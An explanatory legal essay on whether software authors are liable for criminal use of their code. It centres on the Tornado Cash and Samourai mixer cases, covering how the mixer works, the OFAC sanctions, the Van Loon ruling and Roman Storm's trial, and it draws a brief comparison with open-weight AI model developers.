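# Are Software Authors Liable for What Others Do With Their Code? The Crypto Mixer Cases and What They Mean for AI Developers

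## What is permissionless software, and how could its authors be liable?

Permissionless software is software that anyone can use without anyone's approval, including the author's. Much of it runs on blockchains, which are public ledgers maintained by many independent computers. A smart contract is a program stored on such a ledger that runs automatically when someone sends it a transaction. Its author can make it immutable, so that nobody, including the author, can alter or remove it. Programmers have built exchanges, betting markets and mixers this way. Mixers break the visible link between the source and the destination of cryptocurrency. Some of their users are thieves, and because nobody can switch off an immutable mixer, governments have pursued the people who wrote the code.

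Mixers exist because blockchains offer so little privacy. Every payment on Ethereum, the blockchain whose currency is ether, is permanently public, and a user's only protection is a pseudonymous account number, called an address. *Tornado Cash and Blockchain Privacy* (Nadler and Schär, 2023) explains that anyone who connects an address with a person can read that person's entire history. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a 2024 US appeals court decision by Judge Don Willett, describes a man who used the mixer Tornado Cash to donate to the Ukrainian war effort so that Russian hackers could not trace the gift to him. North Korean hackers used the same mixer to launder funds they had stolen. Nadler and Schär cite estimates from analytics firms that almost 30 percent of Tornado Cash deposits were illicit.

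Developers including Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev launched Tornado Cash in 2019. It is still heavily used. Tornado Cash and one other mixer accounted for about 95 percent of mixer transactions on Ethereum in 2025, according to *How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers* (2026). Its contracts held about $673 million in October 2026, according to the *Tornado Cash* page on L2BEAT, a website that tracks blockchain projects.

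### One transaction, step by step

Suppose Alice has 10 ether at an address her business partners know, and wants to spend it without them watching. She starts at the front end, the website or app most people use to reach a protocol, though the protocol also works without it. The front end is ordinary web code, and today the holders of a token called TORN vote on which version is official. Alice can also run her own copy, which is safer because a corrupted front end can steal deposits, a weakness attackers exploited in 2024.

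Her software picks two long random numbers, k and r, which together form her secret note. It then computes C = H₁(k‖r), where ‖ means that the two numbers are joined end to end and H₁ is a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a short fingerprint from which nobody can work back to the input. Alice sends C and 10 ether to the smart contract for the 10-ether pool. Other pools take 0.1, 1 or 100 ether. Everyone in a pool deposits the same sum, so the amount doesn't distinguish one deposit from another. The contract adds C to a list with room for 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, deposits.

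From then on, the contract holds the ether, and only someone with the note can withdraw it. If Alice loses the note, she loses the money, and anyone who copies the note can withdraw the money before she does. The developers have no other way to withdraw it. They could once update the pool contracts, but they permanently gave up that power in 2020, around the time of a public ceremony with 1,114 contributions. The contributors jointly generated the numbers on which the pool's security depends, and each was supposed to destroy a secret afterwards. If at least one did, nobody can forge a withdrawal.

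Alice now waits, because her privacy depends on how many other users' deposits could be mistaken for hers. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) reports 60,073 deposits into the 10-ether pool and 58,542 withdrawals from it up to 19 June 2025, which left 1,531 deposits inside. An onlooker cannot tell which deposits those were, so to an onlooker more than 1,531 deposits were possible sources of the next withdrawal. That number shrinks when users are careless, for instance when they withdraw at once or reuse an old address.

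To withdraw the money, Alice creates a new address, and her software computes a zero-knowledge proof that she knows the two numbers behind one of the fingerprints on the list. The proof convinces anyone that this is true and reveals nothing else. She also discloses a second fingerprint, φ = H₂(k), made from the first number alone. The contract checks, without any human involvement, that the proof is valid and that φ has never appeared before. Nobody can match φ to C without the note, but the same note always produces the same φ, so a second attempt to spend it fails. The proof also covers the destination address, so anyone who intercepts it and changes the address to redirect the money makes the proof invalid.

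Every Ethereum transaction requires a fee, known as gas, and Alice's new address has no ether to pay it. If she sent ether there from her old address, she would recreate the link between the two addresses that she was trying to break. She therefore gives the proof to a relayer, a third party who submits the withdrawal, pays the gas and takes a fee from the amount withdrawn. In an example from Cristodaro and colleagues, the relayer keeps 0.02 of 1 ether. At that rate, Alice would receive 9.8 of her 10 ether.

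A relayer can refuse to serve Alice, who can then find another or pay the gas herself, but it never has custody of her ether. Relayers join an official list by staking TORN. On most relayed withdrawals, a separate contract charges the relayer a further fee and, as Willett describes, pays it to token holders who have locked up their TORN to vote. Those holders can change the list, the website and the router, a contract that passes deposits to the pools by default, but they cannot change the existing pools, which according to L2BEAT have "no admin, pause, or upgrade path".

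### Authors, operators and custody

An author writes or publishes software, while an operator runs a service for users and can change it, refuse a user or switch it off. One person can be both, and most of the argument over Tornado Cash concerns how far its founders were also operators. *How does Tornado Cash actually work?*, a summary of a code review published by the advocacy group Coin Center, reports that nobody can change the core contracts. In its statement on Storm's conviction, the Department of Justice stressed that the founders paid for critical infrastructure and made millions of dollars in profits. These accounts are compatible, because Coin Center is describing the contracts and the prosecutors are describing the business that grew up around them.

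Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin wallet with a mixer called Whirlpool, looks more like an operated service. In their indictment of its two founders, Justice Department prosecutors alleged that the men controlled it, arranged payment for its web hosting, and charged users a fee to enter a pool, generally 3.5 to 5 percent of the sum.

Custody means holding the keys that move the money, which is narrower than controlling a service. With a custodial mixer, customers send coins to an operator and trust it to send the same value to a new address. The operator could steal the coins. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Crypto privacy after sanctions* points out that the operator also knows who paid whom, and could keep logs or cooperate with the authorities. With a non-custodial design, only users hold the keys, so they need not trust anyone not to steal their coins or to keep their payments private.

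Coin Center goes further and denies that Tornado Cash mixes anything. It compares Tornado Cash to a room full of safe deposit boxes, where each visitor takes out what they put in. The comparison is right about control, since only the holder of a note can withdraw. It is less convincing about the money, because a note entitles Alice to 10 ether from a shared balance, and the contract keeps no record of which ether was hers.

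A company can run a service without custody of its users' funds. Exodus, a firm in Omaha, offers a free wallet whose users keep their own keys. It also ran a support desk, and in 2017 and 2018 it earned a fee when users traded through its partner exchanges. That combination led to a sanctions settlement, described by OFAC (2025), the US Treasury office that administers sanctions.

### The routes to liability

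The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions, lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. OFAC keeps the list of blocked persons, and Americans may not deal with anyone on it. In August 2022 OFAC added Tornado Cash to the list, including its smart contracts. Such a listing makes the software unlawful to use but does not in itself punish anyone for writing it. Authors risk liability themselves when they serve people in a sanctioned country. The wallet maker Exodus agreed to pay $3,103,360 over 254 occasions on which its staff helped users in Iran. OFAC did not treat publishing the wallet as a violation.

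Section 1960 of the federal criminal code (18 U.S.C. § 1960) makes it a crime to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. It covers businesses that lack a required state licence, have not registered with FinCEN (the Treasury bureau that regulates money transmitters), or move funds the defendant knows are linked to crime. In August 2025, a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run such a business. The law is hard to apply to software authors because it is far from obvious that someone who never holds money "transmits" it.

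Conspiracy and aiding laws make a person liable for a crime that someone else commits. A conspirator agrees with another person to bring the crime about, while an aider intentionally helps it succeed. Publishing code for strangers is not an agreement with them, so prosecutors charging conspiracy have to show some other agreement. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) reads the licensing charge against Storm and Semenov as alleging one between Tornado Cash and its relayers.

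Victims can bring similar claims in civil court. Someone whose ether was stolen and sent through a mixer might sue the mixer's author for knowingly assisting the thief. In copyright law, a person who distributes a tool and encourages others to infringe with it can owe damages for their infringements. Lawyers call all of this secondary liability because it depends on a wrong that somebody else committed. A civil claimant needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

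Negligence and product liability concern the author's own failings. To win in negligence, a claimant must show that the author owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused the harm. Product liability makes suppliers pay for injuries from defective goods, sometimes even if they took every care. Anyone who sues a software author on these grounds faces two obstacles. Courts have long disagreed on whether software counts as a product, and the author can argue that the criminal caused the loss.

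### States of mind

These routes differ in what the author must have known or wanted. At the bottom of the scale is strict liability, under which good faith is no defence. DLA Piper calls section 1960 "essentially a strict liability crime" when prosecutors charge it without a conspiracy. A developer whose app forwards customers' payments, and who honestly believes that no licence is necessary, could be guilty. (Where the charge is that the business moved criminal funds, prosecutors must still prove that the defendant knew where they came from.)

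Negligence is carelessness about a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. A programmer who releases a wallet without testing its random-number generator, and so gives thousands of users guessable keys, has been negligent even if he never thought of the danger.

A reckless person sees the risk and goes ahead anyway. Pertsev's conviction in the Netherlands rests on something close to recklessness. The District Court of Oost-Brabant, in *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*, found that he "accepted the risk" of foreseeable and evident use by criminals. Pertsev had argued that the design left him no way to prevent abuse. The judges replied that he and his co-founders chose the design, and that if he had wanted the power to act against abuse, he should have built it in.

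Knowledge means awareness of the facts. Exodus's support staff had it, because users generally told them that they were in Iran. In twelve replies, the staff also showed that they knew something about the law. They explained that an exchange was blocking Iranians because of US sanctions or other US law, and then recommended a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location. OFAC found this conduct wilful, a term lawyers generally reserve for people who know that what they are doing is unlawful. OFAC's starting point for the penalty was $377,700 for each of those twelve replies and $1,000 for each of the other 242.

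Purpose, the most demanding standard, requires that the person want the crime to happen. A programmer who builds a payment tool at a ransomware gang's request, in return for a share of the ransoms, has that purpose. Hardly any author of general-purpose software does, so the hard cases fall under less demanding standards and involve people who knew that some of their users were criminals and carried on.

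### Where AI comes in

The developer of an open-weight AI model is in much the same position as a mixer's author. Anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it themselves. The developer cannot then see or refuse their requests, or take the copy back. Agent frameworks connect an AI model to tools, accounts and memory so that it can act for a user. Their developers also lose control of the copies people install on their own machines. Some control may remain over related parts of the system, as it does with Tornado Cash's website and relayer list. If a framework sends its requests to a model on a company's servers, that company is an operator and can cut the user off.

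The comparison has at least one weak point, which is that users can alter a model's weights but nobody can alter an immutable contract. A modest amount of further training can remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests while leaving most of its abilities intact. The original developer can therefore argue that somebody else's changes caused the harm, and a claimant can answer that the developer foresaw those changes and released the weights anyway. No such dispute can arise over a Tornado Cash pool, which handles every withdrawal exactly as its authors programmed it to. People can copy the pool's code, change it and publish the result at a new address, as Nadler and Schär observe, but the new pool starts out empty and so lacks the users who made the original worth using.

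## Can a government sanction software that nobody owns?

So far, the US government cannot sanction software that nobody owns or can control. OFAC put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that OFAC had no power to list the mixer's immutable contracts, because the sanctions statute covers only property and nobody can own those contracts. OFAC can still sanction people involved with such software, and one of Tornado Cash's founders was still on its list in late 2025.

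### The listing and the reasons for it

OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, three months after it sanctioned another mixer, Blender.io. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022) that Tornado Cash was the first software protocol on the list with no company or other entity behind it. The listing covered the website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts, at least twenty of them immutable. From that day, Americans with ether in the pools needed a licence from OFAC to take it out.

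The Treasury's case rested mainly on North Korea's use of the mixer. Its announcement, *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), said that more than $7 billion had been laundered through Tornado Cash since 2019. That included over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking group, in the largest cryptocurrency theft then known. At least another $103 million came from two thefts in the summer of 2022. The Treasury also said that Tornado Cash had "repeatedly failed to impose effective controls" against laundering.

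The $7 billion figure is doubtful. If almost 30 percent of deposits were illicit, as the estimates cited by Nadler and Schär suggest, $7 billion of illicit money would imply total deposits of more than $23 billion. The Treasury more likely counted everything that had ever passed through the mixer. The evidence about Lazarus is much stronger, because the ledger is public up to the point where money enters a pool. OFAC followed 2,001 ether from the thieves' main address to a second address, which then sent 2,000 ether to Tornado Cash in batches of 100. Willett, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, also accepted that North Korea put more than 65 percent of its stolen cryptocurrency through mixers in 2021, up from 21 percent in 2019, and spent the proceeds on weapons programmes.

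The listing soon affected people who had never used the mixer. GitHub, a site where many programmers share code, took down the Tornado Cash code, and two contributors lost their accounts. According to the digital-rights group EFF (2023), this hindered Matthew Green, a professor who used the code to teach privacy technology. EFF wrote to OFAC on his behalf. Five weeks after the listing, OFAC published guidance allowing Americans to copy, publish, discuss and teach the code as long as they did not transact with Tornado Cash. EFF welcomed the guidance but pointed out that it did not cover developing the code further or reusing it in another mixer. The guidance also applied only "absent additional facts", which gave programmers little certainty.

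In November 2022 OFAC replaced the August listing with a new one that covered 53 Ethereum addresses. The replacement, announced in *Treasury Designates DPRK Weapons Representatives* (2022), added a second legal ground, support for the government of North Korea. OFAC also had to explain who it thought Tornado Cash was, because IEEPA covers only property in which foreigners have an interest. Blockworks' *Tornado Cash Redesignation* recounts that Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center had argued that Tornado Cash was not such property. WorldECR's *OFAC clarifies definition of designated 'Tornado Cash person'* reprints OFAC's answer, which described Tornado Cash as an organisation with two parts. One part consisted of the founders and other developers, and the other was the DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, in which TORN holders vote. OFAC added that it had not listed any of these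 people individually "at this time".

### The users' suit

Six users had already sued in Texas in September 2022, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. One of them was the man who had donated to Ukraine. Their main claim relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency actions that exceed the agency's legal powers. The listing could stand only if Tornado Cash was a foreign "person" (a term that includes organisations), the smart contracts were property, and Tornado Cash had an interest in them.

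In *Order* (2023), Judge Robert Pitman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas ruled for the government on all three points. He deferred heavily to OFAC, writing that in national security matters an agency's application of its own regulations must stand unless it is "plainly inconsistent" with them.

Pitman readily found that Tornado Cash was an organisation, because it had advertised jobs, kept a fund to pay contributors and set up a system for paying relayers. The users objected that many people hold TORN without meaning to vote, and he answered that many shareholders don't vote either.

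On property, Pitman relied on OFAC's regulations, which define the term to include "contracts of any nature whatsoever". He classed the smart contracts as unilateral contracts, which are promises to anyone who performs some act, such as a reward offered for finding a lost dog. The users had themselves compared a smart contract to a vending machine, and he replied that a vending machine is this sort of offer.

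As for the interest, the DAO earned fees in TORN when users withdrew through relayers, as they did in about 84 percent of transactions. The users who sued argued that a power company profits from hot weather without owning it. Pitman answered that the company owns its equipment, and that the smart contracts were Tornado Cash's equipment.

### Why the appeals court reversed

On 26 November 2024 a unanimous three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed Pitman's decision. Willett, who wrote the opinion, ruled only on whether the contracts were property. He took no position on whether Tornado Cash was an organisation or had an interest in the contracts.

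The law on deference changed between the two rulings. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, decided in June 2024, the Supreme Court ended the forty-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now find the best reading themselves. Willett therefore asked what "property" meant to ordinary readers in 1977, when Congress passed IEEPA, rather than whether OFAC's reading was permissible.

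Dictionaries from the period define property as whatever "is or may be the subject of ownership". The Treasury accepted much the same definition in its brief, but argued that an owner need not have absolute control. Willett replied that an owner must have at least some control. He also cited the right to exclude others, which the Supreme Court has called one of an owner's most essential rights. Nobody can exclude anyone from a Tornado Cash pool, so in his view nobody can own one.

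That conclusion depends on a change the developers made in 2020. Until then, each pool contract named an operator, an address whose holder could replace the component that checks withdrawal proofs. The developers installed a final version of the component, built with the numbers from the public ceremony, and then set the operator to an address for which nobody has a key. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, dates this change to May 2020. Willett's opinion treats the ceremony as the moment control ended. Control actually ended when the operator address changed, but the legal result is the same.

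An abandoned car is still property, because somebody could tow it away and keep it, but nobody can ever take charge of an immutable pool. Willett pointed out that the sanctions had not changed this, since the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money after the listing. He also noted that anyone can send ether from a pool to any address without the recipient's consent, so a person could break sanctions just by receiving it.

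The Treasury's fallback argument relied on OFAC's own definition of property, a long list that includes money, cheques, patents, contracts and services and ends with "any other property". Willett held that OFAC lost under this definition too, which suggests that *Loper Bright* mattered less than it might seem. But he interpreted the regulation himself, whereas Pitman had asked only whether OFAC's reading was plainly inconsistent with it, and a more deferential court might have done the same as Pitman.

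Willett reasoned that everything on the list is something a person can own, and that broad words in a list take their meaning from their neighbours. The Treasury compared the pools to patents and copyrights because Tornado Cash allegedly profited from the pools. Willett replied that people own patents and copyrights. (AI model weights could be a different case, because developers often release them under a licence.) He added that the profits came from the contract that keeps the relayer list, not from the pools, and that the DAO can change that contract. He also said the Treasury had not shown that any foreigner had locked up TORN to collect those profits.

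He next considered whether the pools were legally contracts. A contract needs at least two parties, and a person who uses an immutable pool is dealing only with code. The owner of a vending machine can withdraw the offer to sell by unplugging the machine, but the developers of Tornado Cash had no such control over the pools. Willett added that if they had ever made an offer, they revoked it when they gave up control. That argument is the least persuasive step in the opinion, because the pools went on doing exactly what the developers had advertised.

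Willett's reasoning on services is also open to question. He wrote that a service involves human effort and the pools involve none, so they are tools that people use in performing a service. But many things that people call services, such as an automated car wash, need hardly any human effort once built. His fallback argument was better. He argued that even if the pools provide a service, Tornado Cash doesn't own it. A client may have a right to legal services without owning the lawyer.

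Inversecondemnation (2024), a blog on property law, accepted the court's conclusion but thought that immutable contracts fit badly into any traditional idea of property. Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of leaving uncontrollable technology outside OFAC's reach, but said that Congress, which had written the statute years before the modern internet, would have to fix them.

### The delisting

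The Treasury did not appeal, as the law firm Venable notes in *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025). On 21 March 2025 it removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list. The removal went further than the ruling required because it covered the website as well as the smart contracts, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*. In a statement quoted in WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025), the Treasury presented this as its own choice, saying it had exercised its "discretion" in view of novel legal and policy issues.

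On the same day, government lawyers told Pitman in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2025) that the case was now moot, meaning he had nothing left to decide. The users objected that a dismissal would leave the Treasury free to list the same contracts again. Pitman agreed with them on 28 April. He wrote in his order, quoted in Bitcoinist's *Crypto Privacy Victory*, that the government had not ruled out making "precisely the same" designation in future. He declared the listing unlawful and permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

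Coin Center had brought a parallel suit in Florida in October 2022, lost in the district court a year later, and appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. After the delisting, both sides asked the appeals court to end the case. In July 2025 the court vacated the judgment against Coin Center and sent the case back for dismissal as moot. The Eleventh Circuit therefore never ruled on whether the listing was lawful, and the government cannot rely on its Florida win as precedent.

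### What OFAC can still sanction

*Van Loon* binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Judges elsewhere may follow or reject it. But a user who lives in one of those states can challenge a listing there, and an order setting the listing aside would ordinarily lift it for everyone.

The ruling does not protect contracts that somebody can still change. Willett noted that the developers could make such contracts unusable by disconnecting them, which is a form of control. For Tornado Cash, these would include the contract that keeps the relayer list. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the Treasury stressed the distinction between changeable and unchangeable contracts in a court filing just before the delisting, and emphasised that the judges had not decided whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that OFAC could list.

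This gives developers a reason to give up control of their software. Keeping the power to upgrade a contract lets a developer repair bugs and perhaps shut out thieves, but *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink*, an article in Bloomberg Law, warns that it may also bring the contract within OFAC's authority. Giving up that power avoids this risk but may not help with other legal risks. The Dutch judges who convicted Pertsev held it against him that he had helped to design a mixer he could not control.

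OFAC can also list individuals. In August 2023 it listed Semenov, a Russian national with an address in Dubai. When it removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025, it amended his entry but kept his property blocked, as PolicyRisk's *OFAC yanks Tornado Cash off sanctions list* reports. OFAC's online list still included him in late October 2025, under a North Korea sanctions programme. OFAC never listed Storm or Pertsev. The Lazarus Group remains under sanctions, so a person who deliberately helps it can break the law even if the software they use is not sanctioned. Prosecutors charged Storm with conspiring to violate those sanctions.

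The appeals court also did not decide whether a listing like this one violates freedom of speech. The users had lost on that argument before Pitman and did not pursue it on appeal. *Van Loon* rests on the wording of a statute, which Congress can amend.

### Attempts to restore the power

Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat, has tried more than once to change those words. In 2025 he proposed an amendment to the GENIUS Act, a bill on stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value). The amendment would have let the president sanction smart contracts directly. Coin Center objected, in *An amendment to the GENIUS act would give the President unchecked power*, that the president could ban Americans from using a contract that had no connection to any sanctioned foreigner. The act became law without the amendment.

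Reed tried again in May 2026 with an amendment to the Clarity Act, a broader cryptocurrency bill. Bankless, a cryptocurrency news outlet, describes the amendment as a direct response to *Van Loon*. According to a brief published by the Senate Banking Committee, every Democrat on the committee voted to restore the power, but the bill offered only a weaker "special measure" against mixers. The brief objected that this measure would leave people in the United States free to keep transacting. The Clarity Act failed in the Senate in September.

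Supporters of the power say the sanctions worked. *National Security Advisory*, a 2026 paper by Senator Elizabeth Warren's committee staff, reports that they cut activity on Tornado Cash by 60 percent. The paper adds that suspected North Korean hackers used the mixer in 2026 to help pay for preparations for a $285 million theft. In remarks quoted by The Rage, Van Valkenburgh answered that no government could effectively sanction immutable software without banning publication of the blockchain itself, and that the attempt "would only ban Americans from using good privacy tools".

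Van Valkenburgh is right that a listing cannot stop a withdrawal, but the fall in activity is evidence that a listing changes behaviour. We cannot tell from the 60 percent figure who left. Law-abiding users had the most reason to go. According to Bitcoin Magazine, the Treasury acknowledged in a March 2026 report to Congress that people lawfully use mixers to keep their wealth, business payments and donations private. If these users left, their departure would still have hampered the thieves somewhat, because stolen money is easier to trace in a smaller pool.

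## What were the developers of mixers convicted of?

US courts have convicted three mixer developers of conspiring to run a business that transmitted money they knew to be criminal. The two founders of Samourai Wallet pleaded guilty in July 2025. A week later, a jury convicted Roman Storm, a developer of Tornado Cash, but could not agree on whether he had also conspired to launder money or violate sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn his conviction, and she had not ruled by late August 2026.

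### The charges against Storm

In August 2023, a year after OFAC sanctioned the mixer, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Storm and Semenov with three conspiracies. Storm was in custody the day the indictment became public, according to Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025). Semenov has not stood trial.

The laundering count alleged an agreement to hide the origin of criminal money, and the sanctions count alleged an agreement to deal with the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group. Those two counts together carry up to 40 years in prison. The remaining count, under section 1960, carries up to five.

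Prosecutors at first relied on two parts of section 1960, alleging that Tornado Cash had failed to register with FinCEN and that Storm knew it was moving criminal money. In May 2025 they dropped the registration allegation, citing a new Justice Department policy. White's *The Tornado Cash case*, a newsletter article written during the trial, argues that prosecutors still wanted to tell the jury that Storm should have screened his users, but could no longer point to a regulation that required him to.

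The change also hurt the defence. L33tz reports in *Roman Storm Should Not Be Acquitted, Government Says* that Judge Katherine Polk Failla barred Storm from mentioning FinCEN at all, because registration was no longer an issue. The jurors therefore never heard that senior FinCEN staff had doubted whether Samourai, another non-custodial mixer, was a money transmitter. L33tz writes for The Rage, a news site critical of the prosecution.

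### The prosecutors' case

Storm's trial opened in July 2025 and lasted four weeks. Prosecutors set out to show that he had run a business and not merely published code. According to their summary of the evidence in the IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* (2025), the founders built the mixer's main features, advertised untraceable transactions and cashed out more than $12 million.

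Much of the evidence of control concerned the front end. Peppersec, the company behind Tornado Cash, paid for Infura, a cloud service that the front end relied on. Storm's lawyers replied that the front end was not essential and moved no money, which is true of the pools. But when Failla later asked whether the front end was the main way people used Tornado Cash, Storm's lawyer Brian Klein repeated that it was not essential, which did not answer her question.

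Prosecutors also relied on the relayer list, which the developers introduced in March 2022. In the prosecutors' view, the list improved users' anonymity and, because relayers had to stake TORN to join, raised demand for the founders' token. Klein answered that the list only made the mixer more decentralised, and that Storm never earned fees from it. Both sides could be right about the money, because a founder who holds TORN can profit by selling it at a higher price without collecting withdrawal fees.

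Prosecutors said Storm was personally aware of many cases in which criminals used the mixer, involving more than $1 billion. The largest was the theft from Ronin, a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity. The FBI publicly blamed the Lazarus Group for the theft, and Storm and his colleagues continued to run the service while the stolen money kept arriving. This is the strongest part of the case that Storm knew about the criminal use, since he could hardly claim to have missed the FBI's announcement.

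A lawyer for BitMart, an exchange that hackers had robbed, also wrote to Storm asking for help recovering the stolen money. Storm replied that he could not help because he did not control the pools. Prosecutor Ben Arad called this a lie, arguing that Storm controlled "the Tornado Cash protocol as a whole". But Storm was right on the point that mattered to BitMart, because controlling the website or the relayer list would not have let him withdraw a thief's deposit.

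The founders did add one safeguard by connecting the front end to a list of sanctioned addresses maintained on the blockchain by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Prosecutors dismissed it as "window dressing". A thief could easily get around it by moving the money to an unlisted address first, or by reaching the pools without the official front end.

An expert witness for the prosecution testified that the developers could instead have set up a registry of users. By the time of the Ronin theft, nobody could add such a requirement to the existing pools. The developers could have required registration on their own website, which would have turned away many casual users but not a determined thief. They could also have built new pools that accepted only registered users. Storm's lawyers argued that prosecutors were in effect demanding a completely different service.

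### Weaknesses in the evidence

Some of the prosecutors' evidence was poor. Their indictment quoted a message in which Pertsev seemed to ask how to go about "cashing out 600 mil" after the Ronin theft, but he had only forwarded it from a journalist at the news site CoinDesk, who wrote it while researching an article. White reports that prosecutors partly admitted the mistake but argued that Pertsev had adopted the message by forwarding it. That argument is weak, because people often forward journalists' questions without endorsing them.

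The prosecution's first witness was a woman who had lost about $250,000 in an investment scam that began with a WhatsApp message from a stranger. A firm she hired to trace the money told her that $150,000 of it had gone to Tornado Cash. Taylor Monahan, an independent investigator, traced the money again and concluded that none of it had gone there. The scammers had used a service that exchanges one cryptocurrency for another and batches customers' deposits, and the firm had apparently mistaken another customer's money for the stolen money.

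Prosecutors then called an IRS agent, who traced the money with a method called "last in, first out". It assumes that the last money to enter an account is the first to leave. Suppose a scammer pays $1,000 into an exchange service just after an unrelated customer has paid in $1,000, and the service then sends $1,000 to Tornado Cash. The method attributes that payment to the scammer even if the service sent it for the other customer. On cross-examination, the agent agreed that the analysis did not prove the hacker had moved the woman's money into Tornado Cash.

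These errors hurt the prosecutors' credibility more than they weaken the main claim. The disputed $150,000 is a tiny fraction of $1 billion, and tracing the Ronin money doesn't require the "last in, first out" method. OFAC had already traced most of that money to the mixer.

The criminal share of the mixer's business is less certain. Klein put it at no more than 15 percent over the period covered by the charges, while L33tz puts it at 10 percent. Klein's figure is plausible, because prosecutors' total of more than $1 billion is roughly 14 percent of the $7 billion that the Treasury said had passed through Tornado Cash. Nadler and Schär cite an estimate of almost 30 percent, about twice Klein's figure.

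Storm's lawyers did not deny that criminals had used the mixer. According to the DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), a summary by an industry group that supports him, they argued that Storm had no agreement with any criminal, had no control over the protocol when criminals used it, and did not profit from that use.

### The verdict

On 6 August 2025 the jury found Storm guilty on the section 1960 count but deadlocked on the other counts, which Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) describes as more serious. Prosecutors can retry him on those counts because a deadlock is not an acquittal.

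Programmers cannot tell from the verdict which of Storm's activities were criminal, or which of the prosecutors' arguments persuaded the jurors. On the verdict form, published as U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *United States of America v. Roman Storm* (2025), jurors could only tick "guilty" or "not guilty" for each count. The form contained no questions about whether Storm controlled the mixer through the website, the relayers or something else, or about when he learned that it was moving stolen money.

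Failla seemed unsure that the conviction would stand. Explaining why she did not expect Storm to flee, she said the stability of the verdict was "very much in play" and that section 1960 raised perhaps the most interesting legal issues of any count.

### The motion for acquittal

On 30 September 2025 Storm filed a Rule 29 motion asking Failla to acquit him on all three counts. On such a motion, a judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to prosecutors and may acquit only if no rational juror could have found guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Storm mainly argued that failing to prevent a crime is different from agreeing to assist it.

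Failla heard both sides for more than three hours on 9 April 2026. Baydakova's *No Acquittal For Storm Today*, also in The Rage, reports that Failla spent little time on the meaning of money transmission and passed over the free-speech arguments. She was more interested in what Storm would have had to do to join a criminal conspiracy, and in whether any of it had happened in Manhattan.

Prosecutors did not claim that creating Tornado Cash was a crime. At the hearing, Klein said nobody had shown that the founders designed it for criminals, and that the government accepted that mixers are legal. He argued that prosecutors were really accusing Storm of carelessness, because they kept listing precautions he should have taken. Failla rejected that description because she thought the government was relying on things Storm had done, but she left open whether they were enough to convict him.

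Failla then asked, "At what point, factually, did criminal liability inhere?", in an exchange quoted in L33tz's *Acquittal For Storm?*. Arad answered that every step Storm took to further the service was a criminal act. He said Storm could have withdrawn from Tornado Cash without shutting it down. Failla said she would be concerned if the theory was that Storm became a criminal merely by keeping the business running while knowing that some people misused it.

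Storm had no power to shut down the pools, so it would be odd to punish him for not doing so. Arad's answer avoids this problem, because Storm could have stopped paying for the website and working on the software. Klein asked the harder question of when Storm should have stopped. He said nobody knew whether 15 percent of the money being criminal would be enough. Arad's reasoning does not depend on a percentage, but that makes it hard to see how the developer of any popular privacy tool could safely continue after learning of the first serious crime committed with it.

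The judge was also sceptical of the claim that improving the mixer was criminal. She pointed out that improvements to Windows, such as a better choice of background colours, please criminals as well as everyone else. She asked whether the government was saying that Storm intended his improvements to help criminals or only that they had that effect, and she doubted that there was evidence of intent.

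Arad replied that innocent users' deposits had helped to conceal the stolen money, and so were "dirtied" by it. Failla told him that he had been doing better before he started talking. Arad was right that every deposit in a pool helps to hide the others, but by his argument, any improvement that attracted honest users would contribute to laundering.

She was less sympathetic to the defence on other points. She said she had not seen Klein's idea of the front end as a "neutral tool" in case law. She also noted that the founders had worried about criminal liability in their internal messages, though she added that this might not amount to guilt. Another of Storm's lawyers, Keri Axel, compared him to a merchant who knowingly sells sugar to an illegal distillery but has no stake in it.

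### Why the place of trial matters

None of the founders lived in New York. To try a conspiracy in Manhattan, prosecutors must show that the conspirators made their agreement there or that one of them acted there to advance it. Prosecutors pointed to a hacker, BitMart's lawyer and an investor in Peppersec, all based in New York City, and to Infura's use of a Manhattan bank.

The defence disputed each of these links to Manhattan. It argued that the investment was irrelevant, that the hacker had used Tornado Cash to fund an address before his crime, not to launder the proceeds, and that Peppersec had paid Infura either in cryptocurrency or through a bank account in Buffalo, which is in a different federal district. According to Baydakova, neither Failla nor the jury seemed convinced at trial that Manhattan was the right place.

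A ruling for Storm on this ground would be of little use to other programmers, because it would not decide whether his conduct was a crime. It might not end his case either. In *Smith v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may retry a defendant whose first trial took place in the wrong district.

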